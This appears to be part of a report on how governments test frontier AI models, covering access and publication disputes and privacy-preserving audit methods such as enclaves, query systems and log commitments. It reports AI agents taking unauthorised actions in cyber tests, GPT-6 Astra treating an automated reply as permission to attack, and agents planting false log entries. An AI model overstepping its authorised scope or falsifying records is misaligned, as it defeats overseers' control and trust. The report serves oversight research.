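AISI also published its own mistakes. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet this way, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. Irregular was much less open about its own breaches that summer.

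AISI could switch off Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters because it was a trusted testing partner, and it worked with both companies on the investigation afterwards. OpenAI published its own account, which confirms that AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks. AISI didn't say in its post whether either company saw a draft or asked for changes. It also planned an outside review by METR, and in October it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

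The September results are a useful check on what OpenAI had told customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. In its own simulation, AISI found that Astra overstepped more often than Sol. Both findings could be correct because the tests differed, but a customer who read only the system card would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

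AISI's review of the transcripts also showed that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Neither older model asked for permission. A developer given only a score of 29.2 percent would know that something was wrong, but with this detail it could also improve how its agents request permission.

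AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI published its results 25 days after the system card, so some customers had to decide whether to use Astra before they could read them. Help Net Security doesn't report when OpenAI received the findings. An institute that tests before release could publish at least a one-sentence conclusion on release day, provided it has finished checking the result.

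### Joint tests and exchanged findings

Governments can share their testing work by examining a model together, exchanging results or comparing methods. In April 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts, according to AISI. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that year, then did the same with OpenAI's o1.

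In July 2026, a month after the White House stopped the American centre from publishing, AISI released the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The assessment found that Kimi trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A partner can therefore still release some results when one government stops publishing. This was an easy case, though, because the finding flattered American companies. It is less clear that AISI could have released a joint finding that embarrassed one of them.

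Governments can share testing methods more easily than findings. AISI agreed with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on good testing practice and exchange research, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul that July to compare methods. This work doesn't require disclosing a developer's secrets, but sharing a finding about an unreleased model does. A developer that gave one government access may also not have agreed to let a second read the results.

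Governments classify information that could damage national security, which also limits what testers can share. If testers compare a model's pathogen instructions with secret intelligence about where real weapons programmes have failed, their conclusion may be secret too. They might be unable to show it to an allied institute, or even to the engineers who need to fix the model, unless those people have security clearance. The testers could still tell the engineers which type of answer to block without explaining how they knew it was dangerous.

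CAISI's role in 2025 was to lead unclassified evaluations, which avoided much of this problem. As a civilian agency, it could share findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told Hindustan Times that such sharing would be unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

Export rules can prevent a joint test from starting. They restrict sending sensitive technology abroad and can apply to showing it to a foreign national inside the country. Earlier in 2026, the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British testers couldn't lawfully use the models under such a broad rule without an exemption, even if the two institutes had agreed to share access.

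### American testers first

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the American government had reviewed them. Business Standard says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

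A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before American partners received the models. This is reasonable if a model can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software. AISI's accident in July might also have made American officials cautious, although they didn't cite it, and tests that developers commissioned themselves led to worse breaches that summer.

The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have seen Astra first, or officials may have applied the policy less consistently than they claimed.

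Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. AISI could presumably still use Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, but it couldn't learn how the model behaves with fewer safeguards. Losing this access mattered because Mythos 5 had carried out most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July tests.

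On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. When a reporter asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

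OpenAI, at least, has continued to cooperate. AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, and OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. As in August, AISI disclosed an error of its own, a misconfigured router that had given the models an easier start than it intended.

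### What the White House accord adds

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 does little to clarify who in government should receive test results. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit would therefore naturally go to the company's own directors. By November, the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, La Nación reports.

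The president's new AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times doesn't identify a legal basis for this requirement or say which agency would receive the reports.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. Unless its rules require members to share test results with government institutes, an institute would presumably get those results only if somebody chose to send them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. One possible role is to combine test results with intelligence that no company has, and to warn hospitals, banks and the government's own departments about the findings.

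### The case for and against voluntary agreements

Voluntary testing can move much faster than legislation. AISI appears to have used what it learned from July's accident to test Astra before the model's release in early September. A legislature could hardly have defined the new danger in that time, let alone required a test for it.

Voluntary agreements may also make developers more candid, because they have less to fear from showing an unfinished model to testers who can't fine them. But if the White House can use the results to delay a release, a developer may become as guarded as it would be with a regulator, and it would lack the legal protections that regulated companies usually have.

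The institutes also have rare expertise. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, but none found by the American centre. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way round the safeguards of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's advice may have contributed to this improvement, but the figures don't show how much was due to the developers' own work.

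The main weakness of voluntary testing agreements is that a developer can withdraw when it expects a bad result, and a government can tell it to withdraw for reasons unrelated to safety. Secret terms make this worse, because readers can't tell whether an institute found nothing, wasn't allowed to look or agreed not to publish.

Political control also affects which faults get tested. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, criticised the renamed American centre for serving as industry's main point of contact and moving away from its predecessor's work with universities and civil society. She expected problems such as discrimination to receive less attention. The pharmacy assistant's fault of giving out lethal doses might also be too ordinary for a centre focused on national security.

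In Britain, too, the prime minister received the December findings before AISI published them, according to TRT Haber. That seems proper, since a government may need to protect its own systems before attackers read the report. But the public got the British findings the next day or soon after, while the American centre's assessments have stayed private since June.

Governments could fix some of these problems without making testing compulsory. They could publish the standard terms of their agreements, including who may read the results and who decides whether to publish them. An institute could also list every model it asked to test but didn't receive, much as Transluce plans to disclose the requests that OpenAI refuses. De Zoete's letter did this for one model. A regular list would show when a developer had quietly withdrawn, though it couldn't force the developer to come back.

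## Technical methods for checking records without handing them over

Government testers, auditors and researchers often need an answer from a record more than a copy of it. A university group studying the complaint agent, for example, may only want to know how many complaints about dosage the agent closed before a human read them. Some methods let a developer answer such a question without handing over the complaints, and others let an outsider check that the answer is true. A few also hide the outsider's test from the developer, which could end the deadlock over who shows their material first.

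### Query systems

In a query system, the records stay on the developer's computers and outsiders send programs to them. PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined, works this way. The university group would use it as follows:

1. The developer puts the complaints on a server, along with a mock set that has the same fields but invented contents.
2. The researchers write a program to count the wrongly closed complaints and try it out on the mock set.
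3. They submit the program with rules stating which records it may use, when it may run and who gets the result.
4. The developer's staff read the program and approve or reject it.
5. The server runs the program on the real complaints and releases only the result, such as "212 of 1,900".

The researchers learn the approved number and which fields the records contain. The developer learns exactly what the researchers asked, so a query system is a poor choice for a tester who needs to keep a test secret.

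The researchers must trust the developer to run their program on all the real complaints. The developer depends on its own reviewers to notice when harmless-looking counts could identify someone. If one query counts the insulin complaints from a village branch and another counts the same complaints without those from vets, the difference may show that the village's only vet complained. A developer can reduce this risk by refusing very small counts, limiting the number of queries or adding small random errors to the results.

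Most of the time spent on a test goes to reviewing it. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial of PySyft by OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI. Creating, approving and running one test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that went to moving the data and running the test. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of biology data. Lawyers and security staff would presumably need much longer to approve a test on real secrets.

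PulseAugur's *EleutherAI and OpenMined enable third-party LLM data safety evaluations* reports a demonstration of the same approach on a language model's training data. By April 2026, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, had signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST says the results will inform voluntary standards.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

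The test in the 2024 trial ran inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that can run a program on data the machine's operator cannot read, and can prove which program ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use enclaves for biometric log-ins.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the proof works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate, so anyone can recognise the chip's digital signature. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software inside and signs it, producing a statement called an attestation. Ideally, most of that software is open source, so an outsider can rebuild it, calculate the hash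 independently and check whether the two match.

To run the 800 questions about drug interactions on the pharmacy assistant, the two sides would take these steps:

1. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side checks the attestation.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions and marking program.
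4. Each side approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

The tester learns the score, and perhaps the assistant's answers, but never sees the model's weights. The developer doesn't see the questions and learns the score only if both sides agreed. Both must trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it won't conspire with the company that runs the machine. They also need the software inside the enclave to be free of serious flaws. Researchers have broken into enclaves, for example by working out secrets from patterns in a chip's activity.

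This secrecy creates a security risk, because a developer that can't see the questions can't notice a tester asking for pathogen instructions and keeping the answers. If the enclave released only a score, the tester couldn't keep the answers, but a red-teamer needs to read each answer before choosing the next prompt. Enclaves therefore suit prepared tests better than open-ended attacks.

### The 2026 pilots with Google

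In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on what *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls a proprietary "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is far from Google's most powerful.

AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, ran one test with prompts from MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test, using its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

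OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. This is an advance on the 2024 trial because both sides had something worth protecting. But the testers had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders couldn't inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary, and they couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint.

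Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose all of this and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. A tester that suspected Google might cheat would have had good reason not to accept it. Running the enclave on another company's cloud and having an independent body verify the attestation would remove much of the problem.

Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilots show that the method can run, but not that it finds anything other tests miss. They cite chipmaker NVIDIA's figure that enclaves add less than 5 percent to the computing work, but don't report measuring it themselves. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles. The pilots also ran on a single graphics chip, so they didn't test the method on the largest models, which need many chips working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)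 concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before regulators can rely on them.

A neutral intermediary is simpler to set up. NIST (2026) began a programme in July that tests providers' models on shared tasks and keeps the test data out of training.

### A detailed test: *Attestable Audits*

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage method for showing customers that the model they are using is the one an auditor tested.

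In the optional first step, the developer loads its model into an enclave, which makes a compressed copy that needs less memory. The enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and the copy.

In the second stage, the auditor agrees on the test with a regulator, then loads the test program and questions into a new enclave. The developer loads the model. The enclave keeps both sides' programs from interfering with its own code, runs the test and produces one overall result. It then publishes a signed statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model and the test.

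In the third stage, a customer uses the model. An enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer. The family of the customer who took an overdose could use this statement to prove which version of the assistant gave the advice and what its audit score was.

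Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and used it to run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, compressed to 4-bit precision. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (news articles to summarize) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers). They repeated the tests without an enclave, and with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

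| | Enclave | No enclave, same number of processor cores | No enclave, same hourly price | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

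Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU and was about 110 times slower. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't build one.

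Even the prototype is affordable for a small test. If the pharmacy assistant's 800 answers averaged 200 tokens each, the enclave would take about a day and cost just over $9, compared with 13 minutes and 19 cents on the GPU. Model size is a more serious limit, because the prototype's enclave had too little memory to hold even a small model uncompressed.

The first stage proves that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A developer could have the copy audited and sell the original. In this experiment, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, though they also ran with different settings, so compression may not explain the whole gap. An auditor should test the version customers will use, or run enough of the test on both to show that the difference is small.

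Everyone must also trust Amazon, which supplied the secure hardware. Running the audit separately on several manufacturers' chips would let each customer choose which one to trust, but the model and the test would leak if any one of the chips were insecure.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would avoid relying on a chip manufacturer at all. The most relevant type, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For a test, it would work like this:

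1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model's weights.
2. The tester sends the questions.
3. The developer runs the model and produces the answers, plus a file that it could not feasibly have made unless the model with that fingerprint gave those answers.
4. The tester checks the file on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights.

The tester learns the answers and knows that the developer didn't substitute a safer model. The developer keeps its weights private, but it normally sees the questions because it has to run the model on them. Both sides must trust the mathematics and the software that carries it out. They also need a way to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model customers are using.

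The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the amount of computation they need. Schnabl and colleagues say that one leading technique is orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes the computation as prohibitive compared with enclaves. The proofs may be useful sooner for small calculations, such as showing that a developer added up its test scores correctly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these proofs, enclaves and other ways of checking AI systems at a meeting in May.

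### Committing to a log and opening a sample

A developer can also use digital fingerprints to show that it hasn't changed its records. Changing even one comma in a file changes its fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. Publishing the fingerprint therefore commits the developer to the file's contents without revealing them.

For a large log, the developer and an auditor could do the following:

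1. The developer adds some random characters to each record, so that nobody can guess a short one, and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint represents the whole log.
3. It publishes that fingerprint somewhere it can't edit, such as a public register.
4. The auditor then chooses 50 records at random.
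5. The developer hands over those records and the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one. For a log of a million records, this takes about 20 fingerprints per record.
6. The auditor repeats the calculation. If the developer has changed one of the chosen records since publication, the result won't match.

The developer first gives the auditor digital fingerprints of all its records, and only then learns which 50 the auditor wants to read. If the developer changed a record after that, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The auditor reads the 50 records and learns almost nothing about the contents of the rest. The auditor must trust the fingerprinting method, and the developer must not be able to predict which records the auditor will choose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that people have long checked outsourced computing this way, and applies the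 idea to training and running AI models.

Suppose 5 percent of the records are altered, and an auditor who would recognise any altered record checks 50 chosen at random. Each record checked has a 95 percent chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 50 are unaltered is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. The auditor therefore has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one altered record. The chance of finding none falls below 5 percent with 59 records and below 1 percent with 90.

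Sampling is much worse at finding rare alterations. If 1 percent of the records are altered, a sample of 50 misses them all about 60 percent of the time, and the auditor needs 299 records to bring that below 5 percent. If a developer has rewritten one damning email among 10,000 records, a sample of 50 has a 0.5 percent chance of including it. An auditor should therefore also ask for specific records, such as every complaint that mentions a hospital.

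The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise an alteration. A mismatched fingerprint reveals a change made after the fingerprint was published, but a record that was already false by then will still match. To catch a false record of this kind, the auditor needs another source, such as the customer's own copy of the chat. If the auditor can recognise only half of the alterations in the first example, the chance of missing them all rises from 8 to 28 percent.

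For the same reason, a commitment can't show that a log was complete or truthful when the developer published the fingerprint. The developer could have deleted a complaint beforehand or never recorded it at all. The false entries that agents planted in the Hugging Face transcripts would also have matched their fingerprints.

Publishing a fingerprint every hour would leave less time to alter the log before each one. Independent counts would help more. If the pharmacy chain's systems show 12,000 chats on Tuesday and the developer's log contains 11,400, the auditor knows that some chats are missing from the log, but not which ones.

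### When more queries can replace deeper access

All of these methods can limit what a tester sees, but how much a tester needs to see depends on the question, as Goyal and colleagues found in experiments published in November 2026. They varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. Access ranged from a model's final output down through its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts. They measured computing power by the size of the auditor's "probe", a small neural network trained to do the audit.

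| Task | Models audited | Amount of data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with the larger probes; deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped in the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | With only the final output, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had |
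| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | One hidden layer helped a lot; further layers added little |

In the first task, more queries could replace deeper access because the auditor could estimate the gap between the two groups from the outputs alone. That gap is a difference between two averages, and an auditor can estimate an average more accurately with more examples.

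The final output gave no useful clue that a response had been swapped, because Goyal and colleagues had chosen each false response to look plausible. They scored the probes from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Access to the raw score from which the model derives its final output added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

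In lie detection, more data could partly make up for missing access. The probes scored 0.90 on the same scale with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. The results varied by model, and on Mistral's model, extra data could make up for the missing hidden layers.

An auditor should therefore ask whether the outputs alone could reveal the problem. If they could, a developer that won't open its model can reasonably offer more queries and computing power instead. If someone may have chosen the outputs to look normal, more outputs may not help. An enclave might then be a good compromise, because it could run the auditor's probe on the hidden layers and release only the verdict.

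The results may not carry over to commercial systems, because the classifiers had only five inputs each. The researchers also trained their probes using known correct answers, whereas a real auditor seldom has thousands of examples already marked as honest or false. The language models were more realistic, but the researchers trained those probes on lies that the models had been told to tell. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on that type of lie but only 0.67 on new types, and extra data sometimes made them worse. A developer could fairly argue that deeper access would not have solved this problem. An auditor could reply, as Goyal and colleagues accept, that a different method might have made better use of the access.

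### Which objections the methods answer

These methods work well when a developer fears that its data or model will be copied. A query system lets researchers count complaints without receiving copies of them, and an enclave lets them test a model without receiving its weights. Enclaves also address testers' fear that their questions will leak into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

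These methods don't reduce a developer's liability and may increase it. A signed statement that the assistant failed a safety test on March 3 is better evidence than a red-teamer's two-page account, because the developer can't plausibly dispute which model failed or when. A published fingerprint also makes it harder to get rid of an embarrassing record unnoticed. A developer with a good safety record might welcome this, but one that fears lawsuits has another reason to refuse to use these methods.

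These methods also can't make a dangerous conclusion safe to publish. An enclave can hide the pathogen questions and the model's answers, but publishing the result may still reveal that a particular model gives working instructions. Before the test starts, somebody has to decide who will receive the result.

Choosing the test questions is the hardest problem to solve with technology. An enclave can prove that the agreed test ran correctly, but an easy test will still produce a properly signed and misleadingly good score. The developer has to approve the code, so it can reject a test it expects to fail. It could also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention one leading developer that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Registering every test before it runs, and listing those a developer refused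 or abandoned, would make such selection much harder to hide.
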